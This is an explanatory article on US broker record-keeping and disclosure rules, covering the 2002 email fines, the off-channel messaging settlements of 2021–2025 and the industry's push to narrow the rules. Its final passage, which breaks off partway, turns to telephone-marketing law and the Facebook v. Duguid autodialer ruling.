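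In *Modernizing Delivery Under the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), SIFMA, the successor to the Securities Industry Association, complained that the SEC had not revisited its guidance in over 25 years. It asked for new rules and for an exemption from the E-SIGN Act, which generally requires a consumer's consent before a firm can replace legally required written information with an electronic version. The SEC could have loosened its guidance by issuing more, but it could not use guidance to remove a requirement set by Congress. The Act does let agencies exempt types of record from the consent requirement after giving the public a chance to comment.

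On July 16, 2026, the SEC proposed Regulation E-Delivery, which would switch the default for investor disclosures to electronic delivery. According to Almazora (2026), *SEC moves to make electronic delivery the default for investor disclosures*, a firm could deliver electronically if the investor had supplied an electronic address, the firm had clearly disclosed that it would use the address for this purpose, and the investor had not opted out.

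Under the proposal, a firm could send a document directly if the document contained no personal financial information. Otherwise the firm would send a notice pointing to a website. Investors who now receive paper would get two paper notices before the switch, and anyone could still ask for paper free of charge. The proposal includes the E-SIGN exemption. It would also repeal Rule 30e-3, which gives funds an alternative way to deliver shareholder reports.

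The rule would be an optional safe harbor, meaning that a firm that met its conditions would have satisfied its duty to deliver. It would not change the delivery requirements of FINRA, tax law or workplace pension law, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC's Proposed Reg E-Delivery* (2026), so a broker might still have to mail some documents. The older guidance would remain in effect wherever the new rule did not expressly replace it. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Regulation E-Delivery* (2026) notes that the SEC stopped short of "access equals delivery", the idea that posting a document online is enough by itself.

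The fund and annuity industries welcomed the proposal, and Almazora quoted no opponents. The Investment Company Institute estimated that funds and their shareholders could save $3 billion to $4 billion over five years, and said that 87% of older shareholders supported the change. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents the annuity industry, stressed that investors would still have a choice.

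The proposal has a drawback to weigh against the savings, though. Someone who rarely checks email currently gets paper documents by default. That person would instead have to notice and respond to one of two letters, or risk missing later documents.

Comments were due by September 21, 2026, according to WilmerHale (2026). The SEC must vote again to adopt the rule, and the 1990s guidance applies unless it does.

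## Enforcement, from the 2002 email fines to the messaging-app cases

The SEC told brokers in February 1997 that they had to keep business email. Nearly six years later, it fined five large firms for failing to do so. Regulators had been investigating whether banks' stock analysts tailored their recommendations to help the banks' investment bankers. They asked for documents that the banks could not produce, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service.

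### The missing emails of 2002

On December 3, 2002, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray each agreed to pay $1.65 million. The SEC (2002) described poor record-keeping. Some firms copied email onto backup tapes for disaster recovery, then reused the tapes, often within a year, although the rule required them to keep the messages for three years. Some relied on employees to save email on their own computers and had no system for checking that they did. Firms sometimes erased a computer's hard drive when its user left. Much of the surviving email was unsorted, so a firm might be unable to find a message it still had.

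The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings. Each promised to review its procedures and to confirm in writing within 90 days that it had adequate systems. The SEC (2002) called the violations willful, but explained in a footnote that a firm acts willfully if it intends the act, even if it does not know that the act breaks a rule. The SEC, the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange each received $550,000 of every fine.

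Morgan Stanley was soon in worse trouble. In December 2000 the SEC had subpoenaed its emails about the allocation of shares in initial public offerings and, in a covering letter, reminded the firm of the 1997 release. Morgan Stanley answered that it had already overwritten its tapes from 1999. It also said repeatedly, including in its July 2002 written defense in the case that led to the $1.65 million fine, that it had stopped reusing tapes in January 2001.

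Neither statement was true, according to the SEC's *Complaint* of May 2006. Starting in May 2004, the firm found more than 10,000 tapes, most of them in places where it normally stored email backups, including about 1,400 at an office in Brooklyn. Some dated from 1999. In July, nine of the firm's lawyers learned that some of the Brooklyn tapes held email, but the firm did not tell the SEC until late October, after an anonymous tip had prompted an investigation. The tapes eventually yielded 14.3 million emails that nobody had searched. Meanwhile, SEC staff had been questioning witnesses on the assumption that they had all the relevant messages.

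Morgan Stanley had also kept overwriting tapes until at least December 2002, the month of the first fine, and destroyed at least 200,000 emails. It settled for $15 million, again without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Sued for Repeated E-Mail Production Failures* (2006). The SEC charged it with failing to hand over records promptly, which is a separate duty from keeping them. The penalty was nine times the earlier one, presumably because of the false assurances.

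The 2007 case concerned customers, who usually have to take complaints against American brokers to arbitration, where they depend on the firm to hand over its documents. Morgan Stanley's retail brokerage told many of them, and several regulators, that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had destroyed its email servers and all earlier email. FINRA found that the firm had in fact restored millions of those emails from tapes stored elsewhere, then lost many of them by overwriting the tapes and letting employees delete messages.

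When the NASD charged Morgan Stanley in December 2006, the regulator's head of enforcement said that the outcomes of hundreds of arbitrations might be in doubt. Morgan Stanley replied that it had done nothing wrong and that the regulator's demands were disproportionate, the NZ Herald reported. The firm settled the following year for $12.5 million without admitting the charges. Of that, $9.5 million went into a fund for customers who had been denied emails or updates to a supervisory manual. Customers who had been denied emails could take a standard payment, which FINRA estimated at $3,000 to $5,000, or ask for the surviving messages and let an administrator decide on an amount up to $20,000.

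By then, Morgan Stanley had fixed the underlying problem. In early 2003 it had started using a searchable archive that captured email as employees sent and received it, but such an archive could not capture WhatsApp messages between personal phones.

### Why bans on texting failed

After the NASD and FINRA issued their notices, large firms banned staff from sending business messages by personal text or WhatsApp. Staff sent them anyway, as did the brokers and traders they dealt with at other companies.

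If traders ignore a ban on unapproved messaging and move their conversations to their own phones, a firm that searches its archive in response to a subpoena will miss those conversations. Investigators then get an incomplete answer, even if everyone who prepared it was honest. But the other participant in each conversation may have kept a copy and may also receive a subpoena.

The derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), learned of the texting at JPMorgan while investigating some of the bank's trading. It had subpoenaed the bank's communications, and a third party then supplied texts and WhatsApp messages with JPMorgan traders, some of which the bank should have produced. When CFTC staff raised the matter, the bank said it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding, according to the CFTC (2021). A third party also alerted the CFTC to messages at Bank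 of America.

Bank of America had already had a warning in 2018, when it looked into eleven employees and found that a co-head of global rates trading had hundreds of messages on unapproved channels. It later gave some employees phones on which it could monitor texts, but did not check that staff used them. A subsequent review of thirty employees' personal devices found that the vast majority had broken the policy. These facts come from the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, and the bank admitted them.

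Supervisors often broke the rules themselves. At JPMorgan, managing directors and other senior supervisors openly used personal devices to discuss the firm's securities business. The CFTC found the same at the other banks it charged. A junior trader could hardly refuse to join a chat that the head of the desk had set up, and a manager who texted clients was unlikely to report anyone else for it.

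Regulators disagreed somewhat about why people used chat apps for business. CFTC commissioner Johnson (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Orders*, emphasized the apps' convenience and warned that it must not override customer protection. Commissioner Goldsmith Romero (2022), in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable*, called the practice deliberate evasion and pointed out that much of it predated the pandemic, so working from home could not explain it. Convenience and evasion were probably both motives. Some traders set messages to erase themselves, which is hard to attribute to convenience, but a banker who answers a client's text by text may not be trying to evade anything.

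### From JPMorgan to the last settlements

On December 17, 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC. The SEC's case covered January 2018 to November 2020, and the CFTC's went back to July 2015. Unlike the firms in 2002, JPMorgan admitted the facts and acknowledged that it had broken the law. It also admitted that it had often failed to search employees' personal devices when answering SEC subpoenas. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) also announced investigations of other firms and gave an email address where they could report themselves.

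The SEC began a sweep of brokers in September 2021, according to *16 "At One Blow"* (2022), by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Staff asked each firm to collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of senior and junior bankers and traders. The sample was enough to show whether the ban worked, so staff did not need to suspect any particular trade.

On September 27, 2022, the SEC (2022) announced settlements with fifteen brokers and one investment adviser over record-keeping failures at every firm. Together they paid just over $1.1 billion. The firms belonged to eleven financial groups, which settled with the CFTC (2022) on the same day for more than $710 million.

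| Firm | Paid to the SEC | Paid to the CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan (2021) | $125 million | $75 million |
| Bank of America | $125 million | $100 million |
| Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS | $125 million each | $75 million each |
| Nomura | $50 million | $50 million |
| Jefferies | $50 million | $30 million |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million | $6 million |

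The SEC's penalties fall into bands. Eight groups paid the same amount as JPMorgan, so the SEC seems to have set penalties by the size of the firm rather than the number of missing messages. The CFTC apparently did adjust for conduct. It fined Bank of America $25 million more than comparable banks, and Nomura $20 million more than Jefferies, although the SEC had fined Nomura and Jefferies the same amount. Bank of America and Nomura were the two firms where the CFTC described traders deleting messages during an investigation.

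All the firms admitted the facts, except that Bank of America and Nomura neither admitted nor denied some of the CFTC's findings. Every firm also accepted undertakings, which are commitments beyond paying a penalty. Each had to hire an independent consultant to review its policies on personal devices and how it disciplined employees who broke them. It then had to adopt the consultant's recommendations, let the consultant check its progress a year later, and have its internal auditors do a separate check. It also had to tell the SEC when it disciplined an employee over off-channel messages.

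The form of the settlements also made each broker that settled "statutorily disqualified", so it had to apply to FINRA to remain a member and accept a plan of heightened supervision, according to *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* by Cook, FINRA's chief executive, and Ruppert, a senior colleague. FINRA normally handled fewer than five such applications a year from SEC settlements with undertakings. Between 2021 and 2024, 77 of its members settled on these terms, so it had to write a standard supervision plan.

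In August 2023 the CFTC also fined BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Wells Fargo $75 million each and Bank of Montreal $35 million (FX News Group, *CFTC imposes fines of $260M on BNP Paribas, SocGen, Wells Fargo*). These penalties brought its total fines over private messaging past $1 billion (Khasawneh, 2023, *CFTC breaches $1 billion for fines in WhatsApp crackdown*).

The SEC also brought cases against investment advisers, which manage money for clients and have their own record-keeping rule. The 2022 group included one adviser, Deutsche Bank's fund business DWS, which shared its parent's penalty. In April 2024 the SEC fined the adviser Senvest Management $6.5 million in a case that involved no brokerage. Some of Senvest's senior officers had set their personal phones to delete messages after 30 days.

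Firms that reported themselves paid much less. In February 2024 a brokerage owned by Huntington, an Ohio bank, paid $1.25 million after reporting its own violations, while the other groups that settled that day paid between $8 million and $16.5 million. In September 2024 Qatalyst Partners, a small investment bank that advises technology companies, paid no penalty after it reported itself, cooperated and promptly fixed the problem. The discount is hard to measure, because a small firm would have paid less than a large one anyway. But a firm that found texting on its managers' phones now had a reason to tell the SEC before a third party did.

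The SEC announced its last group of messaging-app settlements on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration. Twelve firms, nine of them investment advisers, paid a total of $63.1 million. Blackstone paid the most, $12 million, and PJT Partners, which had reported itself, paid $600,000. Brokers in this group got easier terms. Most did not have to hire a consultant or report disciplinary action to the SEC, and they avoided disqualification. Some firms that had settled earlier asked for the same treatment and the SEC refused, though FINRA then began easing its own supervision plans.

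### Fines in 2002 and in the 2020s

The SEC reported 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties over off-channel messages since the start of its 2022 fiscal year in October 2021. Its new leadership disowned the cases in the same document, the enforcement results for fiscal 2025, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog reproduced. The average penalty was about $24 million per action, almost fifteen times the $1.65 million that each firm paid in 2002. Consumer prices rose roughly 70% between 2002 and 2023, so the earlier fine was about $2.8 million in 2023 dollars, and the average was still between eight and nine times as large.

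That comparison understates the change because the five firms fined in 2002 included some of the largest on Wall Street, while the 95 actions included many small firms that lowered the average. Four of the five were fined again in 2022: Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, and Salomon Smith Barney, by then renamed Citigroup Global Markets. Each paid the SEC $125 million, more than forty times its 2002 fine after inflation, and another $75 million to the CFTC, which had taken no part in the earlier case. The fines grew much faster than the firms did. Goldman's 2022 revenue was a little over three times its 2002 revenue, before inflation.

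The SEC could reasonably demand larger penalties in 2021 than in 2002. The 2002 fines penalized bad filing, only a few years after the SEC had first explained how the rule applied to email. By 2021 it had fined Morgan Stanley again, the NASD and FINRA had issued a string of notices, and the firms' own policies showed that they understood what the rule required. This doesn't explain why $125 million was the right figure rather than, say, $40 million. Goldsmith Romero came closest to a justification when she complained that banks waited for an enforcement action before changing their practices, which implies that the earlier fines were too small to make them change.

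### Lost evidence and harm to customers

The regulators' best example is a Bank of America trading desk. According to the CFTC, its head routinely told traders to delete messages from their personal phones. In March 2021, when the bank already knew that the CFTC was investigating the desk's trading, the head told three subordinates to delete their messages and move to Signal, an encrypted app, with messages set to delete automatically. Two brokers at other firms received similar requests, and one deleted his messages. Messages in the Signal chat were deleted daily until the end of May. Even after the CFTC raised the issue with the bank, the desk sent about 250 more Signal messages, some about specific trades. The head continued to run the desk until resigning in 2022. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied this part of the findings.

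The CFTC found that a senior trader at Nomura deleted relevant messages from a personal phone after the agency had asked the trader to preserve them, then made false statements about the deletion. Goldsmith Romero said the deleted messages included incriminating statements about trading.

In a related case, the CFTC sued John Patrick Gorman III, a swaps trader at Nomura, in 2021 for trying to manipulate a price in 2015 and for lying about WhatsApp messages he had deleted. Investment Executive's *CFTC sanctions cover up, dismisses crime* reports that Gorman eventually paid $90,000 for the false statements and that the CFTC permanently dropped the manipulation charges. Critics can object that investigators punished the deletion of messages about a crime they never proved, while defenders can answer that people delete messages to prevent such proof, and the settlement does not resolve the disagreement.

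The SEC's own statements support critics of the cases. In its fiscal 2025 results, the agency said that the 95 actions "identified no direct investor harm" and produced no benefit to investors. This is a serious point because SEC staff had seen messages from the sampled phones and could have brought fraud cases if they had found fraud. In its 2022 announcement, the agency had said only that the firms "likely" deprived it of messages in various investigations.

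The purpose of the record-keeping rule is to let inspectors check whether a firm has harmed anyone, and a firm can defeat that purpose without harming anyone itself. JPMorgan acknowledged that its failures had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and in some instances permanently prevented it. Nobody can say what the lost evidence would have shown. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, cited the 2013 foreign exchange scandal as an example of wrongdoing on unofficial channels. But regulators built much of that case on chat-room transcripts that the banks had kept, so it better illustrates what preserved chats can prove.

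The 2007 Morgan Stanley settlement documents harm to customers better than any of the other cases, because customers went into arbitration without emails that the firm had. The messaging-app cases give good evidence that investigators lost information, and that in a few instances traders intended this. The evidence therefore supports fining firms much more strongly than it supports fining nearly every large bank the same $125 million.

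### Britain and FINRA

British regulators imposed much smaller fines for the same conduct. Ofgem, the energy regulator, fined Morgan Stanley's London business £5.4 million in August 2023 because its energy traders had discussed transactions over WhatsApp on personal phones between January 2018 and March 2020. Morgan Stanley had banned the practice but had not done enough to enforce the ban. The SEC and CFTC had together fined its American business $200 million for the same practice over an overlapping period.

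The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British brokers and banks, chose to review the problem without imposing fines. In August 2025 it reported that banks had improved their monitoring but that staff, including senior people, were still breaking the policies. The wording of the FCA's rules may partly explain why its approach differed from the American one. The FCA requires firms to take all reasonable steps to record relevant messages and to stop staff using private devices that the firm cannot record, so a firm that trained its staff and checked their compliance can defend itself even if someone texts a client. In the United States, a firm breaks Rule 17a-4 if the message is missing, whatever care it took. Its precautions affect only the separate charge of failing to supervise and the size of the penalty.

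FINRA has not followed the SEC in turning away from these cases, as Sullivan (2026) pointed out in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, an August article for accountants. While promising to ease the supervision plans, Cook and Ruppert said FINRA would keep examining firms' record-keeping directly and that its examiners would use the consultants' reports from the SEC settlements to decide where to look.

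## Industry objections and what they achieved

The Securities Industry Association, the brokers' trade group, responded to the 2002 email fines within a day. Its general counsel, Stuart Kaswell, called "business as such" a vague standard and asked regulators to define which internal emails a firm had to keep. He said the industry had been working with regulators for six years to update the record-keeping rules, according to Investment Executive's *SIA calls on regulators to clarify e-mail retention requirements* (2002). The talks would therefore have begun in 1996, the year the SEC promised to discuss storage costs with firms.

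In October 2025 the association's successor, SIFMA, asked the SEC to delete the phrase. The SEC had never defined it, although penalties for missing messages had grown from about $8 million in 2002 to more than $2.2 billion in the SEC's messaging-app cases.

### Whether "business as such" is too vague

Scott Kursman, another of the association's lawyers, said in an interview for McEachern's *Do Not Delete!* that a standard from 1939 may have worked when firms wrote a couple of memos a day. Firms now produced millions of messages, he said, and each understood the phrase differently. The two sides had been close to agreeing on an update when the energy company Enron collapsed amid a scandal over shredded documents. Regulators then decided it was a bad time to relax a record-keeping rule, and a year later they fined the firms.

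Jeffrey Plotkin, a former SEC official, had little sympathy for the industry's objections. He said that anyone who knew the regulations understood that they applied to a firm's securities and investment banking work, not its personnel department or janitors. Many firms had put off improving their systems because of cost or indifference, or because opponents could use stored email against them in court.

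Plotkin was right about most messages, since an order, a price or a stock recommendation is brokerage business under any interpretation. In the messaging-app cases, the banks had banned staff from discussing any business on those apps, so a more precise definition would have made little difference.

Kursman's complaint is stronger when a firm has to decide what it can throw away. Banc of America Securities installed a searchable email archive in early 2001, well before the fines. Its chief compliance officer told McEachern that the firm saved almost every email because it lacked guidance, and that this was expensive and probably somewhat unnecessary.

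The little guidance that existed was also inconsistent. In 1997 the SEC said that a message's content determined whether a firm had to keep a copy. In October 2001, as Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) points out, it wrote that "the content and audience of the message" determined this. A firm could reasonably wonder whether it had less of a duty to keep a message to a colleague than one to a customer.

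A more specific rule might help less than the industry hopes. The SEC's separate rule for investment advisers already lists which messages they must keep by subject, such as recommendations and orders to trade, but the SEC still fined advisers over missing texts.

### The text that SIFMA proposed

SIFMA attached draft amendments to its letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025). A broker would have to keep a written message only if it related "substantively" to underwriting, dealing in or trading securities, or to security-based swaps. The message would also have to be either between a registered employee (one licensed to do securities business) and a customer, prospective customer or other brokerage, or internal and sent to more than one registered employee. SIFMA summarizes this as a duty to keep "client-facing" messages, although the draft also covers some internal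 ones.

The draft excludes emoji reactions, transcripts and recordings of conversations, text in shared documents, and anything "administrative or logistical in nature". SIFMA also wants to exclude whatever people type into AI tools and whatever the tools produce. The change would affect ordinary messages as follows:

| Message | Present rule | SIFMA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A broker texts a customer, "Sell the bonds?" | Keep | Keep |
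| The customer taps a thumbs-up on that text | Keep | No duty to keep |
| The broker texts one colleague, "Sell the bonds" | Keep | No duty to keep |
| A trading head tells three registered traders to sell the bonds | Keep | Keep |
| A stock analyst emails one investment banker about a planned rating | Keep | No duty to keep |

The firm would still have to write a memorandum of each order, so there would be some record of the instruction to sell, but there might be none of the analyst's email. Regulators were looking for emails of that kind in 2002 when they discovered that firms had lost them.

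SIFMA says that firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep more records than the minimum. Many would keep more, but Plotkin's remark about litigation suggests that some would be glad to keep fewer.

SIFMA also says the draft would return the rule to its original intent of covering only formal written communications. That account of the intent is doubtful, because the rule already included inter-office memoranda in 1948 and has never required communications to be formal. SIFMA's argument about telephone calls is better. Many texts replace quick calls that brokers did not have to record, so the switch to texting has greatly increased what firms must keep.

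Under the draft, a firm would still have to decide whether "running late" was logistical or substantively related to a customer's trade. The draft would also create new uncertainty, because its exclusion for shared documents covers text on any "collaborative" platform that lets people edit or view it. SIFMA's examples are SharePoint, Jira and Google Docs, but a bank's lawyers could argue that the wording also describes a group chat.

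### Strict liability

SIFMA objected that a firm broke the rule if a message was missing, however careful the firm had been, and that the SEC's enforcement staff gave no credit for good-faith efforts to prevent or detect off-channel messages. In May 2026 the Investment Company Institute (ICI) and the Investment Adviser Association made a similar complaint in a joint letter about the advisers' rule, which dates from 1961. The cases had shown "the near-impossibility of compliance under a strict liability standard", according to ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

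The complaint is fair for a firm that trains its staff, checks their phones and still misses a few texts, since no employer can stop clients from texting a banker. The SEC cut penalties for firms that reported themselves, but that does little to reward a firm's efforts at prevention. The complaint is much weaker for JPMorgan and Bank of America, where senior staff broke the ban themselves.

The ICI, the adviser association and SIFMA all want a safe harbor. Under SIFMA's version, a firm would not break the rule if it had "established and maintained" reasonably designed policies, and missing messages would not create a presumption that the policies were inadequate. A written ban on texting, with annual training, might well count as reasonably designed. The SEC would then have to prove that the firm had not maintained the ban.

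The FCA requires British firms to take all reasonable steps, which is a stricter version of the same idea. A safe harbor on those terms would protect careful firms but would not excuse JPMorgan.

### What the archives cost

In May 2026 SIFMA supported its request to the SEC with figures from what it called "small informal surveys" of brokers and investment advisers (*Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*, 2026). The firms varied widely in size, and all of them would save money if the SEC agreed. SIFMA did not state how many replied or how it had chosen them.

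Large brokers reported keeping 28 million messages on a typical weekday, and some smaller ones more than a million. From this SIFMA estimated that smaller firms may keep over 250 million messages a year and large firms "over 1 trillion". The first estimate matches a million messages a day multiplied by 250 working days. Multiplying 28 million by 250 gives 7 billion, so the trillion is more than 140 times too high. Even if SIFMA meant all large firms together, about 143 firms would each have to keep 28 million messages a day to reach a trillion.

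The cost figures are more believable. Brokers reported paying between $80,000 and about $37 million a year for storage, and advisers between about $500,000 and more than $10 million. Firms used from three to more than fifty outside vendors to capture messages. One large firm spent 42,320 staff hours a year on retention, roughly twenty full-time jobs. If the broker with the $37 million bill also kept 28 million messages a day, it paid about half a cent per message.

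Firms estimated that keeping only messages to or from registered staff would cut the number they store by 15% to 45%. This would save about $50,000 a year at a small firm and between $3.5 million and $5.5 million at the largest that replied. The one-time cost of changing their systems would be between $6,250 and somewhat more than $500,000.

These savings are worthwhile, but the fines were far larger. A bank that paid regulators $200 million in 2022 would need at least 36 years of the biggest estimated saving to recover the money. That probably explains why 44% of firms surveyed had never permanently deleted messages they knew they did not have to keep, even where they had a policy on destroying documents. SIFMA acknowledged that firms often consider deletion much riskier than storage. Clearer wording would reduce the risk, but a cautious compliance officer facing a nine-figure fine would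 probably still save nearly everything.

### Privacy, harm and regulation by enforcement

To capture business texts on an employee's own phone, a firm has to install software on the phone or inspect it, and may see private messages in the process. The ICI and the adviser association added that requiring firms to keep more records would expose more client information to theft.

The usual answer to the privacy concern is that a firm can issue work phones and keep business off personal ones. This protects employees' privacy if everyone cooperates, but a client who has a banker's personal number may text it anyway. SIFMA's summary proposes excluding unsolicited incoming messages, which would help, but its draft rule for brokers doesn't include that exclusion.

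Critics also cite the SEC's own conclusion that the cases identified no harm to investors. According to lawyers and other specialists interviewed for *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025), the cases pushed firms to improve their record-keeping, and the pressure continued after the large fines stopped. Better records give investors some benefit, though nobody can measure it.

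"Regulation by enforcement" means that an agency makes policy by penalizing firms before telling them clearly what a rule requires. SIFMA accuses the SEC of steadily widening its interpretation without giving guidance on how to apply it to new technology. The accusation is unfair for texting, because the NASD and FINRA had been telling firms since 1998 not to allow channels they could not monitor, and the banks wrote that into their own policies. It is much fairer on the question of which messages firms may discard, which the industry had been asking since 1996 without getting an answer. It is also fair on the size of the fines, for which the SEC published no formula.

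### Petitions and lawsuits

SEC Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda criticized the cases in a September 2024 statement, issued when the investment bank Qatalyst settled without a penalty. According to SIFMA's summary, their main criticism was that the cases had revealed either no violations beyond those of the record-keeping rules or only administrative ones. The two commissioners were in the minority, and the settlements continued until January 2025.

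Brokers that had settled earlier asked the SEC for the easier terms given to firms that settled in January 2025. The SEC refused in April 2025 and again in June, although critics of the cases were by then running the agency. FINRA, which according to Cook and Ruppert had no input into the settlement terms, gave its 77 affected members some relief by easing their supervision plans.

Apex Clearing, a Texas brokerage, was one of 26 firms that agreed in August 2024 to pay a combined $390 million. When the SEC refused to modify Apex's settlement, the firm challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court. Apex argued that the SEC had modified settlements before when later events made them unfair, particularly when firms that settled later got lighter terms, according to GRIP's *Apex and SEC battle over firm's off-channel comms settlement*. At the hearing on March 2, 2026, Judge Leslie Southwick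 said that modifying a settlement was "not an everyday occasion", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Apex Spar Over Off-Channel Communications Sweep Settlement* (2026).

A trade group had more success with a narrower request. In June 2024 it sued the SEC for records showing how the agency calculated the fines. On March 5, 2026, a judge ordered the SEC to hand over the spreadsheets, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Judge Orders SEC to Hand Over Texting Fine Data* (2026). The spreadsheets may eventually explain why so many banks paid the same $125 million, but the order does not change which records firms must keep.

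Nearly every firm settled, so courts had little chance to consider the vagueness argument until the SEC sued Arete Wealth Management in Illinois. The case against the brokerage and its former general counsel and compliance chief concerned an allegedly fraudulent stock offering by a "sham" energy company, whose shares Arete's representatives had sold. The SEC also charged Arete with failing to keep off-channel messages.

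Arete asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the record-keeping rule was unconstitutionally vague and gave firms no fair notice of what it required. It also relied on common industry practice and some commissioners' dissatisfaction with the rule.

On February 26, 2026, the judge rejected those arguments, writing that "as of now, the rules say what they say". Choe and Patrone (2026) discuss the decision for the law firm Milbank in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*. However, the judge dismissed some of the claims against Arete related to off-channel messages, as well as parts of the fraud case, according to Perera (2026) in *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit*.

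This was one trial judge's ruling at an early stage, and it does not bind other courts. But a firm that failed to keep texts can no longer assume that a judge will find the phrase too vague to enforce. The case also weakens the claim that record-keeping charges have nothing to do with protecting investors, since here the SEC brought them alongside allegations of fraud.

### The change of administration

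The SEC's attitude changed much faster than the law. In February 2026, its head of enforcement expressed confidence that many record-keeping violations should not lead to cases (Jarvis, 2026, *Top SEC Enforcer Sees Fewer Cases Over Common Violations*).

In April 2026, about six weeks after the Arete ruling, the SEC disowned the earlier cases in its enforcement results. It found no harm to investors and called the cases "a misinterpretation of the federal securities laws". This position is hard to reconcile with its victory in Illinois, where it had just persuaded a judge that the rule was clear enough to enforce. The ICI quoted the passage in its May 1 announcement to argue for a safe harbor.

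The SEC then put two record-keeping amendments on its 2026 agenda, a public list of the rules it expects to work on. One would clarify what "business as such" means for brokers. The other would address the "appropriate scope" of the advisers' rule and the burden of keeping electronic communications, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The SEC labeled both deregulatory and scheduled the proposals for October 2026. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC might remove the phrase "business as such".

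As of early December 2026, the SEC had apparently published neither proposal, though it had issued others from the same agenda, including one on electronic delivery in July. In early October it proposed easing the rules on advisers' custody of client assets (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). In November it proposed limiting what companies disclose about executives' pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

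The delay may mean little. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) warned in July that such dates are goals, and expected proposals from late 2026 through 2027 and final votes after that. It also advised firms to comply with the rules as written until the SEC amends them.

The industry's arguments alone did not bring this about. Kaswell and Kursman had made the central argument in 2002, and the SEC left the phrase "business as such" unchanged for more than two decades. The same association had more success with storage requirements, which the SEC relaxed within months, in May 2003. Brokers could show that another kind of disk protected records just as well, so the SEC lost almost nothing by agreeing, whereas narrowing "business as such" would mean losing evidence.

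Litigation achieved less. By March 2026 it had produced an order to release spreadsheets and a partial dismissal for Arete, but also a ruling that made the vagueness defense harder to use. The 2025 refusals suggest that even a friendly SEC was reluctant to reopen signed settlements.

The change of administration put people who already agreed with the industry in charge, and the cases stopped. The industry's arguments also played a part. Peirce and Uyeda had voiced its objections while in the minority, and the agenda item on brokers addresses the phrase that Kaswell attacked. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* suggests that the item on advisers may also respond to industry requests.

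So far, firms have mostly gained a decision not to enforce the rule, which a later SEC can reverse without amending it. The federal time limit for seeking civil penalties is usually five years, so if the SEC does not amend the rule, a text that a broker fails to keep in 2026 could still lead to a fine under the administration that takes office in January 2029.

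## Telephone and wiretap laws applied to texts, websites and AI voices

SEC Rule 17a-4 covers new media easily because it applies to every communication about a broker's business. Laws on telephone marketing and wiretapping are harder to extend because many of their provisions refer to a specific machine or act. These laws also let private parties sue for a fixed sum per violation, so judges have had many more chances to decide what the wording covers.

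Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 to curb unwanted sales calls and faxes. Its robocall ban prohibits using an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a cell phone without consent. Its do-not-call provision lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make rules to protect people who do not want sales calls. Anyone who receives more than one "telephone call" from the same company within 12 months in breach of those rules can sue for up to $500 per violation.

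The robocall ban and the do-not-call provision do not mention texts, which were first sent in 1992. In 2003 the FCC declared that a text to a cell phone was a "call" under the robocall ban, and in 2024 it added texts to its do-not-call rules. Courts have mostly agreed with the FCC. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted the FCC's 2003 reading as reasonable.

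### The autodialer definition, phrase by phrase

Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about logins to an account he had never opened. He could not make them stop, so he sued, claiming that Facebook had used an autodialer. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) depended on the Act's definition of an autodialer. The equipment must be able "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called" and to dial them. In the Act, a comma follows "called", and then come the words "using a random or sequential number generator".

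Facebook's system stored telephone numbers and texted them automatically, so it could do most of what the definition describes. The dispute was over the definition's reference to a random or sequential number generator. A random generator makes up telephone numbers, and a sequential one produces them in order, such as 555-0001 and then 555-0002. Facebook used neither, because its numbers came from a database.

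Duguid argued that "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to the nearer verb, "produce", and not to "store". On that reading, a machine that stored numbers and dialed them was an autodialer wherever the numbers came from. Facebook argued that the phrase applied to both verbs. All nine justices ruled for Facebook, although Justice Alito did not join the Court's opinion.

Justice Sotomayor began with the grammatical rule that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to everything in it. Under that rule, "using a random or sequential number generator" applies to both "store" and "produce". The two verbs also share one object, "telephone numbers to be called", so it would be odd to apply the phrase to only one of them. The comma before "using" supports the same reading. She compared the definition to a teacher's rule that students must not complete or check graded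 homework, using homework-help websites, which would be strange to read as a ban on completing homework at all.

Duguid relied on another convention, under which a limiting phrase applies only to the words just before it. The Court answered that it does not use this convention after a tightly joined list. In any case, the words just before the phrase are "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce".

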